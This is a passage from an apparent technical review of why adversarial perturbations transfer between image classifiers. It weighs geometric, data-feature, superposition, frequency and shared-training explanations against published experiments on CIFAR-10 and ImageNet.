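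An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues also suggests that networks don't share their exact linear behaviour around an image. They searched for perturbations only within the small region where a surrogate digit classifier is exactly linear. The search found perturbations that fooled the surrogate for 93% of images, but only 17% of these transferred, compared with 95% for a single larger gradient step. The smaller perturbations may have failed to transfer because they barely crossed the surrogate's boundary. But if so, the larger step's success depends on the network's trend beyond that region, which the gradient at the clean image doesn't guarantee.

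Curvature also matters for universal perturbations, so the geometric explanation does not depend on linearity alone. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) compares flat and curved models of the decision boundary. It proves that small universal perturbations must exist when the boundary curves in the same way along certain directions near many different images, and finds that deep networks' boundaries do curve this way.

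### Do flat regions predict transfer?

According to the flatness hypothesis, another geometric explanation, a perturbation transfers better if the surrogate's loss hardly changes when the perturbed image is altered slightly. The victim's loss surface is presumably a distorted version of the surrogate's, and a broad plateau should survive the distortion better than a narrow peak. Flatness can be measured using only the surrogate.

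*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two measures of flatness, both of which are low in flat regions. Zeroth-order flatness is the most the attacker's loss can worsen within a distance ξ of the perturbed image. First-order flatness is ξ times the largest gradient norm within that distance.

Several results support the hypothesis. In a comparison of attacks on Inception-v3, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) found that transfer had a correlation of −0.87 with the slope of the loss and −1 with the loss's standard deviation nearby. A perfect correlation is suspicious in noisy data and may mean that the comparison covered only a few attacks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) trained a surrogate to match another model's outputs. Perturbations made on the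 aligned surrogate lay in flatter regions and transferred better, even though plain PGD, the attack used, doesn't optimize for flatness. But the training could also have made the surrogate more like the victim models, so flatness may not be the cause.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves that flatness improves transfer, provided that the difference between surrogate and victim is controlled. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) notes that an untargeted perturbation also needs a high loss, since a perturbation in a flat region of low loss does not fool the classifier.

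Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that searching for flatness can hurt transfer. The loss may be level close to the perturbed image but steep just beyond, and an attack that favors small gradients may settle in the level region and overfit the surrogate. They suspect such regions come from unstable training or from the loss function, which can saturate, as cross-entropy does late in a targeted attack. Their untargeted attack, which combines both measures of flatness, transferred better than six earlier attacks. This makes their explanation plausible, though the attack may transfer better for other reasons.

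### Why the boundaries align

Geometry explains why a network is susceptible to perturbations better than it explains why separately trained networks align. A measured cosine or a short distance between two networks' boundaries can help predict transfer, but it doesn't explain the similarity. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) notes that most research on boundaries considers one model at a time. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) still considers single models, measuring how the distance to the boundary grows as a subspace gains dimensions.

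Tramèr and colleagues traced part of the shared vulnerability to the data. They moved images of 3s and 7s towards the average image of the other class, without using any classifier's gradient. Because there were only two classes, every error was also the class the attacker wanted. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. Linear and quadratic classifiers whose weights didn't point along the difference between the class averages were inaccurate even on unaltered images, so accurate ones had to be at least partly aligned with that difference. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%, and the network didn't meet the conditions of the theorem that covers the simpler classifiers.

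A second experiment shows that alignment depends on the data. Perturbations transferred between the linear and quadratic classifiers more than 60% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, but only the quadratic classifier could use it. After training on these images, both classifiers were still vulnerable to small perturbations, but perturbations made for one no longer worked on the other. The types of classifier and the number of pixels hadn't changed, so geometry alone can't explain why transfer disappeared.

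## The explanation from features in the data

Tramèr and colleagues stopped perturbations from transferring by altering two pixels in the training images, so at least part of the alignment between networks comes from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that this happens because ordinary image collections contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a network learns these patterns along with visible ones such as ears and tails, and an attacker who reverses them changes the prediction. Other networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so the same perturbation works on them too.

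This would be a common cause in the sense of the first section, because one property of the data would explain both why networks are susceptible and why perturbations transfer between them. The argument works only if the patterns predict labels in unperturbed images and different networks learn the same patterns.

### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

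E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. A useful feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful if it still points the right way after the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. An attacker can make such a feature point to the wrong class on average.

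For example, suppose that each image has 10,000 pixels, and that each pixel equals 0.5 + 0.01y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single pixel is only weakly correlated with the class, but averaging all the pixels reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.001. The average brightness is then about 0.51 for one class and 0.49 for the other, so it separates them almost perfectly, and its usefulness is 0.995. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can shift the average by 0.031, which lowers its usefulness to −2.1. If the class means were 0.2 from the midpoint instead of 0.01, the usefulness under attack would be 0.84, and the feature would be robust at that budget.

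Ilyas and colleagues also solved a case with two classes whose images follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. If the directions are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose that direction 1 has means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that direction 2 has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The two directions are equally informative, but the classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10. Using both directions instead of direction 1 alone raises accuracy from 84% to 92% but cuts the distance from an average image to the decision boundary from 1 to 0.2. Two classifiers trained separately on enough of this data would have nearly the same weights, so perturbations would transfer between them.

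In this model, adversarial training with a small ℓ2 budget acts as if each direction's variance σ² were larger:

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where 1/λ grows with the budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, the weight of direction 2 falls from 10 to 0.73 and that of direction 1 only from 1 to 0.84. The boundary moves back to a distance of 0.8, and accuracy drops to 86%.

### Training on images without non-robust features

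To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each training image x, they took another image at random and changed its pixels until the robust network's final features matched those of x. They gave the new image the label of x. What remained of the random image was unrelated to that label, so only features that the robust network used should still have predicted it. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

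As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary ResNet-50 in place of the robust one. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original test images, without an attack and under untargeted attacks at two ℓ2 budgets.

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
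| Ordinary training, images matched to the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary training, images matched to the ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the training data influences how susceptible a network is. The result also held when the network trained on the new images had a different architecture from the one used to make them. But the gain was well short of the one from adversarial training, and the experiment did not measure whether transfer also fell, as it should if susceptibility and transfer have a common cause.

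A later check with a stronger attack, AutoAttack, gave a similar result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used a smaller ResNet and found an accuracy of 18.9% under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. When the model was trained without random flips and crops, its accuracy under attack fell to 8.2%.

### Training on relabelled perturbations

The best-known experiment by Ilyas and colleagues does the opposite and leaves only non-robust features to connect the images with their labels:

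1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
3. Perturb the image towards t with 100 steps of PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
4. Replace the image's label with t, so that what looks like a dog may now have the label "ship".
5. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images.
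6. Test the new network on unperturbed images with their correct labels.

If perturbations towards "ship" were just noise that happened to fool the first network, the new network would not learn to recognise real ships from them. The table shows the new network's accuracy on clean test images in per cent. Restricted ImageNet consists of nine groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, and the perturbation budget for it was 3.

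| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, relabelled with a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, relabelled with the next class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet, because guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, while 118 of the 203 original classes in Restricted ImageNet are dogs. The two networks trained on relabelled images also scored 55% and 44% on a newer CIFAR-10 test set, so the result doesn't depend on one test set.

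With random targets, a perturbation might also shift visible features slightly towards the target, and the new network could learn from that shift. Ilyas and colleagues cite a test by Gabriel Goh, a commentator on their paper, that found a small effect of this kind. The next-class version guards against it because a network that relied on visible features would assign each test image to the class after the correct one. The new network chose that class for 16.2% of the images and the correct class for 43.7%.

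Ilyas and colleagues then made the perturbations on an adversarially trained network. Training on those images gave a clean accuracy of 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with next-class targets. In the second case, the network assigned 65.5% of test images to the next class, as it would if it had learned from visible features. The effect therefore requires perturbations from a network that uses non-robust features, not just any perturbed and relabelled images.

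The experiment is strong evidence for the first premise, that perturbations towards a class contain patterns that predict that class in ordinary images. The formal definition also allows a weaker case, described by Goh (2019) in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, in which a useful non-robust feature combines a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. An attacker could reverse such a feature by changing only its useless part. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a network trained on perturbations of that kind would not have learned to classify clean images, as their network did.

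### Do different architectures learn the same patterns?

The second premise is harder to test. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled next-class images made with ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on unperturbed images. They also counted how often ResNet-50's perturbations fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also more vulnerable to untargeted transfer. The same pattern appeared when they counted only images that the victim network assigned to the target class.

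The targeted version is especially relevant here because it rules out the explanation that some victims simply make more errors of every kind. But five architectures are a small sample, and similarity to ResNet-50 could explain both measurements even if the networks share more than non-robust features. An architecture that is good at learning faint patterns might also score high on both. The study appeared a year before the vision transformer, so it does not show whether convolution and attention lead to the same non-robust features.

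### Perturbations without useful features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a discussion of the paper. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gave a method for computing perturbations that are "bugs", meaning flaws of one classifier rather than properties of the data. Nakkiran designed these perturbations not to transfer to other classifiers, and training on images that contained them didn't produce a good classifier.

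A network can therefore be susceptible to perturbations that contain no useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they claim that non-robust features are a cause of vulnerability, not the only one. This matters for the claim of a common cause, because perturbations of Nakkiran's kind might still steer each network if every non-robust feature disappeared from the data. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledged that parts of their account needed to be more explicit.

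Ilyas and colleagues count the same result as support for their account of transfer, because the perturbations that carried no useful feature were also the ones that didn't transfer. This support is weaker than it seems, since Nakkiran designed his perturbations not to transfer, and a perturbation chosen to have little effect on other networks is unlikely to contain patterns that those networks learn. His result shows that usefulness and transfer can disappear together, as the feature account predicts, but it doesn't show that losing one caused the loss of the other.

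### Features that depend on the learning method

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels. They compared ordinary supervised learning with three other methods:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to different images.
- Masked image modelling hides some patches of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
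- Diffusion modelling trains a network to remove noise from images.

They made their non-robust training images using the matching procedure with an ordinary network, not by relabelling. For each method, they trained a network on these images, fitted a linear classifier to the network's features, and tested the classifier on ordinary photographs. They then divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached after training on ordinary images. A ratio of 1 would mean that the non-robust features were as useful as whole photographs.

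On CIFAR-10 the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Contrastive learning had a ratio of 0.433 with non-robust features. By comparison, Li and colleagues list supervised scores of 0.823 for non-robust and 0.854 for robust features from the original study. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised learning, 0.141 with diffusion and 0.074 with contrastive learning. (The paper gives 0.134 as the lowest of the four, which conflicts with the value of 0.074, so at least one of the figures is wrong.)

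Features from networks trained without labels also worked poorly for training with other methods. Training on non-robust CIFAR-10 images made with a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning, but only 18.7% with supervised learning and 10.1% with masked modelling, compared with 10% for guessing.

Similarly, untargeted perturbations transferred well between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNets. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method and not "real" features.

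Part of this barrier may come from the attack's objective. When Li and colleagues perturbed images with the full contrastive objective, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas an attack with the supervised loss reduced it to 0.8%. Replacing the contrastive objective with a simpler one, which only pushes the perturbed image's features away from those of the clean image, reduced accuracy to 33.2% and removed about half of the apparent resistance.

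"Real" is also a stricter standard than the original definition by Ilyas and colleagues, which requires only that a feature correlate with the label. A faint texture could predict "cat" very reliably without helping to fill in a missing patch. The low ratios therefore don't refute the claim that non-robust features help supervised classifiers, but they do count against the stronger claim that the data alone determines which features every network learns.

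Two of the three comparisons are harder to interpret because the architecture differed as well as the learning method. The masked model was a vision transformer, and the diffusion model was a U-Net, a convolutional design that produces images. The contrastive network was a ResNet like the supervised one, so its ratio of 0.433 is the clearest evidence that the learning method matters. The original claim still holds in a narrower form, that supervised networks of different convolutional designs share predictive, fragile patterns. A supervised ResNet and a supervised vision transformer might share them too, but Li and colleagues didn't compare such a pair.

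### Interference between overlapping features

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with n numbers has room for only n perpendicular directions, but a network may represent many more features by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works if most features are absent from most images. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can exploit the overlap.

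Suppose that a layer's direction for "long neck" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 other features. In an ordinary photograph, two of the 50 might be present at a strength of 1, which adds 0.2 to the "long neck" reading. The network can learn a bias of −0.2 that cancels this interference. An attacker who raises all 50 features by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading, which leaves 0.3 after the bias, so the network detects a long neck that isn't in the image. Small contributions add up across features inside the network, as Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels. Gorton and Lewis add that the effect compounds from layer to layer.

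*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested the idea on small artificial models and on vision transformers. Correlations between features in the data and the rarity of each feature influenced which directions overlapped, and the overlap led to predictable weaknesses. If two networks learn from data with the same correlations, they may arrange their features in similar ways, which would be one reason perturbations transfer between them. The paper's claim is only that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. Interference may matter most in networks with too little capacity for what they have to represent.

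The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that vulnerability to perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input's length more than tripled as superposition formed. It also cautions that a formula for an attack doesn't establish that superposition is the source of vulnerability. The evidence it discusses from deep networks is correlations between attacks and the overlap of class directions in the final layer. That analysis did not recover the features of the middle layers, where much of the interference should occur.

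Interference alone also doesn't explain why a network trained on relabelled perturbations can classify clean photographs. If an attacker produces a false "long neck" reading from 50 unrelated features, a new network trained on those features should learn nothing about real ostriches. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if features that occur together in the data also tend to overlap, because the features that interfere with "long neck" could then help to predict it.

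### Shared mid-level features

Another way to narrow the claim is to specify which layers of a network contain the shared features. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) compared images that strongly activate the filters of several convolutional networks. The first layers responded to colours and edges, and the last to whole objects. In the middle layers, the filters of different networks responded to similar textures.

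They used this observation to build an attack, training a generator to move a surrogate's middle-layer features as far as possible from their clean values, within a budget of 10/255 and without reference to any class. Across five convolutional networks, its perturbations changed the predictions of networks other than the surrogate on an average of 86.8% of images. Two earlier generators that used the final class scores reached 76.5% and 73.5%. All these rates are for untargeted attacks.

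The generator still worked well when it was trained on comics or paintings instead of ImageNet photographs, with average success rates on other networks of 88.6% and 85.0% respectively. Success fell sharply when it was trained on chest X-rays. The results with comics and paintings show that the generator didn't need examples of the classes it disrupted, although every surrogate had learned from ImageNet. They favour an explanation based on general textures over one based on patterns tied to particular classes.

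The evidence that middle layers are similar is visual. Nakka and Salzmann did not measure or vary the similarity, and they did not test transformers. Nakka and Alahi's later generators, which also attack a middle layer, worked far less well on transformers, so shared textures may be largely a property of convolutional networks. Disrupting features is also easier than using them to produce a chosen label. A generator that scrambles textures can cause an error without adding any pattern that another network would classify as, say, an ostrich.

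### Low and high image frequencies

Image frequency is how quickly brightness and colour change across an image. A gradual shadow has low frequency, while fur and fine noise have high frequency. If networks respond similarly to one range of frequencies, perturbations in that range should transfer better between them.

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues argue in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) that high-frequency perturbations tend to be specific to one architecture, while low-frequency ones use features that many architectures share. In their attack, an encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent code. The attacker adjusts this code by gradient descent, and a decoder turns it back into an image. Small changes to the code mostly produce smooth changes in the image. The attack also averages over random resizing and cropping,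 and regularly blurs the change to the code.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack had an average untargeted success rate of 86.5% on four victim models (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), compared with 72.8% for the best of seven other attacks. On ViT alone, its success rate was 71.3%, compared with 49.5% for the best alternative. Its perturbations had a larger share of their energy at low frequencies than those of any other attack in the frequency analysis.

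They were also larger, on average, than the nominal budget. The other pixel-based attacks had to keep every change within 16/255, but this one was only penalized for exceeding that limit. A perturbation within the limit has a PSNR of at least 24.05 decibels, and the attack's average was 22.26. That corresponds to a typical change of about 20 brightness levels, above the nominal maximum of 16. In a study with eight participants, people took the attacked images for originals in only 19.0% of trials, compared with 91.5% for clean images.

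The paper's tests make the low-frequency explanation harder to accept. Adding the blur to the basic attack lowered its average success rate from 96.8% to 82.0%, even though the blur suppresses high frequencies. The blur also shrank the perturbations, raising the PSNR from 19.9 to 23.0 decibels, so their size may account for much of the attack's success. Separating the effects of size and frequency would require comparing perturbations with the same norm but different frequencies.

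Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, found a shared component that affects fine detail. They compared perturbations with the image's Laplacian response, which contrasts each pixel with its eight neighbours and is strongest at edges and in fine texture. The cosine between the two was close to zero for a perturbation made on one network, but about −0.2 for the average of the perturbations made for the same image on ten networks, including ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, ViT-B and Swin. The negative sign means that the shared part tends to weaken the image's fine detail.

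A cosine of −0.2 is far beyond chance for vectors of 150,528 values, but this component accounts for only 4% of the averaged perturbation's squared length. Averaging also magnifies whatever the networks have in common. If ten perturbations of equal length shared only this component, each would need a cosine of just −0.06, or about 0.4% of its squared length, for their average to reach −0.2. Liang and Pun call the component critical to the shared vulnerability, which is too strong for a correlation of this size. Their finding is compatible with the view that most high-frequency patterns are specific to one network, since a small part can still be common to all the networks.

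They tested its importance by sharpening images before the attack, adding a multiple of the Laplacian response to each image. This lowered untargeted transfer by an average of 12.7 percentage points across two surrogates, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each tested against 17 victims. Targeted transfer from ResNet-50 to eight other convolutional and transformer-based networks fell from 10.7% to 4.1%, though the test used only two target classes. At the strongest setting, sharpening changed clean accuracy by about 1.5%.

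The experiment goes beyond correlation by showing that transfer falls when the image's fine detail is changed. But sharpening could also make the correct class easier to recognise and so increase its margin on every network. Attacks would then fail more often even if sharpening cancelled no shared component. White-box attacks on the sharpened images would help to separate these explanations by showing whether each network had become harder to attack with its own gradients or only with perturbations made for another network.

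## The explanation from common training

Most of the ImageNet networks in the preceding sections learned from the same photographs and labels, with a cross-entropy loss and similar random crops and flips. Some also started from the same pretrained weights. If training largely determines which patterns a network relies on, networks trained alike could share weaknesses even if their architectures differ. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, so the training objective may matter as well as the data.

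### Separating training from architecture

Researchers can separate the two causes by holding one fixed and varying the other:

| | Same training | Different training |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | Baseline: the networks differ only in their random starting weights | A drop from the baseline is due to training |
| Different architectures | A drop from the baseline is due to architecture | Both causes may contribute |

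If common training is the main cause of transfer, changing only the architecture should reduce transfer slightly, and changing only the training should reduce it a lot.

The baseline is necessary because two runs of the same training recipe produce different networks. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes a suitable design that uses 102 VGG-19 networks, all trained on CIFAR-10 and differing only in their starting weights. Two served as surrogates and 100 as victims, so any difference between the two surrogates' transfer rates comes from chance. Researchers who train only one network per configuration can't distinguish a small effect of architecture from chance.

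That problem affects *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which examines how transfer depends on whether the surrogate and victim share a backbone, pretraining or training data. Sharing a backbone had the larger effect with one attack, while sharing pretraining and training data had the larger effect with another, based on the Carlini-Wagner objective. Because the ranking depended on the attack and each configuration was trained only once, the study doesn't settle which cause matters most.

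### Shared pretrained weights

The evidence is clearer when two models contain the same weights. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) examines attackers who know which public backbone a victim uses but not how its owner adapted it. A thesis that includes the study, *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), reports that it covered 352 models from 21 families of backbones, adapted with four fine-tuning techniques on four datasets. Across more than 20,000 transfer comparisons, the simplest attack, which used only the backbone's feature extractor, worked much better than black-box attacks that query the victim and came close to white-box attacks. Having the backbone's weights was as useful as knowing all the details of the victim's training.

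A fine-tuned model is partly a copy of its backbone, so this transfer is unsurprising. It provides little evidence about a ResNet and a ViT trained separately, which share no weights.

Later training can also undo the effect of shared weights. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer questions about pictures. They kept the language model fixed and changed only the image encoder. One encoder was CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, and the other three were adversarially trained versions of CLIP.

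In untargeted attacks with a budget of 4/255, perturbations made on CLIP caused errors on at most 0.6% of the images when transferred to the three adversarially trained encoders. Perturbations made on one of those three caused errors on 6.0% to 11.8% of the images when transferred to the other two, close to the white-box rates of about 13%. At 16/255, perturbations made on CLIP still almost always failed on the other encoders, but perturbations made on those encoders succeeded against CLIP on 28% to 31% of the images. All four encoders have the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the asymmetry.

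### Slightly robust surrogates

Researchers have varied adversarial training more carefully than any other aspect of training. In the rest of this section, a "robust" network is one trained adversarially, and an "ordinary" network is one trained on unperturbed images.

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50 surrogates adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with random target classes. They used Zhao and colleagues' logit attack, again with 300 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent for three of the training budgets.

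| Victim | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level, whereas the attack's budget allows an ℓ2 norm of about 24. Yet training the surrogate with this budget raised the success rate on ViT more than eightfold. Success peaked at a training budget of about 0.1 for convolutional victims and at a larger one for transformers, then fell as the surrogate became more robust. Against robust victims, success kept rising with the surrogate's robustness.

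The architecture and the attack stayed the same, so these differences can be attributed to the surrogate's training. Every surrogate was a ResNet-50, so the experiments don't show whether a slightly robust ViT would be an equally good surrogate. Springer and colleagues also concluded that ordinary convolutional surrogates were almost useless for targeted attacks on transformers. Better attacks have since made that conclusion outdated. L2T reached 41.5% from ResNet-50 to ViT in the 2026 benchmark.

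The ViT and CLIP victims in the last two rows of the table have nearly the same architecture, but the ViT learned ImageNet's labels and CLIP learned from captions. With an ordinary surrogate, which had also learned ImageNet's labels, the success rate was about ten times as high on the ViT as on CLIP. With a training budget of 1, it was only a third higher. Common training therefore seems to matter most for ordinary surrogates, although the two victims differ in both training objective and data. The 26.7% success rate on CLIP also shows that targeted transfer doesn't require the two networks to have learned from the same labels.

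### Robust surrogates in both families

*Defense That Attacks* adds transformer surrogates. The study covered 36 architectures, each in an ordinary version and a robust version trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The transfer tests used four small surrogates (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNet-v2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger victims, seven of them convolutional. The untargeted attack had a budget of 16/255 and averaged gradients over 20 brightness levels between a black image and the attacked one.

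Robust victims averaged 48.1% accuracy under attacks from ordinary surrogates but only 13.2% under attacks from robust ones. The table shows the fall in accuracy by family, as a percentage of the victim's clean accuracy, calculated from the results for individual pairs of networks.

| Surrogate | Ordinary convolutional victims | Ordinary ViT | Robust convolutional victims | Robust ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
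| Ordinary convolutional | 65 | 37 | 27 | 19 |
| Ordinary ViT | 47 | 60 | 23 | 29 |
| Robust convolutional | 71 | 59 | 86 | 72 |
| Robust ViT | 56 | 53 | 63 | 90 |

For robust victims, a mismatch in training reduced transfer far more than a mismatch in architecture. Against robust convolutional networks, transfer fell from 86% to 63% when a robust ViT replaced the robust convolutional surrogates, and to 27% when ordinary convolutional surrogates replaced them. An explanation from common training predicts this pattern, though architecture still has an effect.

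Common training doesn't explain the results on ordinary victims. Robust surrogates usually worked better on them than ordinary surrogates did, even though the ordinary surrogates were trained more like the victims. Robust surrogates must therefore have some advantage besides resembling the victim.

A robust surrogate isn't always more effective than an ordinary one. The paper describes the advantage as independent of architecture, apart from a minor deviation between ViTs, where an ordinary ViT-Tiny was more effective than a robust one against an ordinary ViT-Base. The same happened with some closely related convolutional networks. Perturbations made with an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for those made with a robust DenseNet-121. When two ordinary networks have very similar designs, their similarity seems to outweigh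 the benefit of a robust surrogate.

The ordinary and robust networks differed in more than adversarial training. The ordinary ones used weights published with the software library TensorFlow, while the researchers trained the robust ones themselves and used no data augmentation for the convolutional networks among them. These other changes could explain some of the difference in transfer.

### Weak transfer at a small budget

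Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests on classifiers seem to contradict these results. They attacked an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 with ten steps of untargeted PGD at a budget of 4/255, using 500 images that all the compared networks classified correctly. Perturbations made on the ordinary network fooled the robust one on 0.4% of the images, and those made on the robust network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. The white-box success rates were 100% on the ordinary network and 32.2% on the robust one. Transfer between robust networks of four different architectures was also rare, averaging 5.8%.

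The choice between targeted and untargeted scoring can't explain why some studies found strong transfer and one found it weak. *Defense That Attacks* and Wang, Zheng and colleagues both used untargeted attacks, while Springer and colleagues found a large benefit from robust surrogates when they used targeted attacks. Scoring may still affect the size of the benefit.

The attack budget explains much more. At 4/255, PGD failed on the robust ResNet-50 for two thirds of the images, so most of its perturbations didn't cross the surrogate's own decision boundary. This is why the lower bound on transfer in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* includes the probability of fooling the surrogate. At 16/255, PGD succeeded on a robust Swin-B for 92.4% of the images. Perturbations made on that network fooled four ordinary networks on 78.5% of the images on average, including 79.0% on the ordinary ResNet-50.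 By comparison, plain PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 6.2% on the other three ordinary networks. The comparison across budgets isn't exact, because the surrogate also changed from ResNet-50 to Swin-B, but that change alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 70 points.

Even at 4/255, the results point in the same direction as those in *Defense That Attacks*. Perturbations made on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of the images, while those made on robust networks with other architectures fooled it on 6.8% to 7.4%. How the surrogate was trained therefore mattered more than whether it had the same architecture as the target.

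The strength of the victims' adversarial training accounts for another difference. In *Defense That Attacks*, robust surrogates did more damage to robust victims than to ordinary ones. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests at 16/255, the robust Swin-B fooled other robust networks on an average of only 36.4% of the images, less than half its rate on ordinary networks. These robust victims were much harder to attack than those in *Defense That Attacks*. White-box PGD at 4/255 overturned 42% of their ViT-B's predictions, whereas a similar attack in *Defense That Attacks* cut ViT-B's accuracy from 68.3% to 13.7%, a relative fall of about 80%. The sets of images differed, so the gap is approximate. A weakly trained robust victim may respond to much the same patterns as a robust surrogate and still have little resistance to a budget of 16/255.

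Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that robust training makes the weaknesses of different networks more alike. As evidence, they divide each transfer rate by the victim's white-box rate. The adjusted rate averages about 18% between robust networks, compared with 5.6% from the robust ResNet-50 to the ordinary one and 1.2% in reverse. The adjustment is reasonable, since a perturbation can't be expected to fool a victim on images whose labels even a white-box attack doesn't change. But some images lie so close to a decision boundary that almost any disturbance changes their label. Since the transfer rates are only 5.8%, a control with random noise would help rule out such images as the cause.

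They also found evidence that doesn't depend on success rates. For each pixel value, they recorded whether the loss gradient was positive, negative or too small to matter, then compared the resulting maps between networks. Maps from ordinary networks had almost no similarity to each other, but maps from robust networks were consistently similar, even across architectures.

The study also reports an average transfer rate of 80.4% at 4/255, but this figure is less relevant because it comes mostly from tests of purifiers, programs that clean an image before a classifier processes it. All of these systems used the same ordinary ResNet-50, whose weights the attacker had, so the result can't be compared with transfer between separately trained networks. Sharing the classifier wasn't enough for transfer, however, because perturbations made through a simple averaging filter succeeded on fewer than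 10% of the images against three of the stronger purifiers.

### What robust surrogates mean for non-robust features

Slight adversarial training makes a surrogate's attacks transfer better. This poses a problem for Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which perturbations transfer because networks rely on the same non-robust features. On that account, training a surrogate to ignore such features should make its attacks transfer less well.

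The contradiction largely disappears when the budgets are compared, because a feature is robust or non-robust only at a given budget. A feature that withstands a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 0.1 may be easy to reverse with an attack that allows a norm 240 times as large. The results suggest that the most fragile features are often specific to one network and that somewhat sturdier ones are more widely shared. They don't show that transfer depends on features that are robust to the attack.

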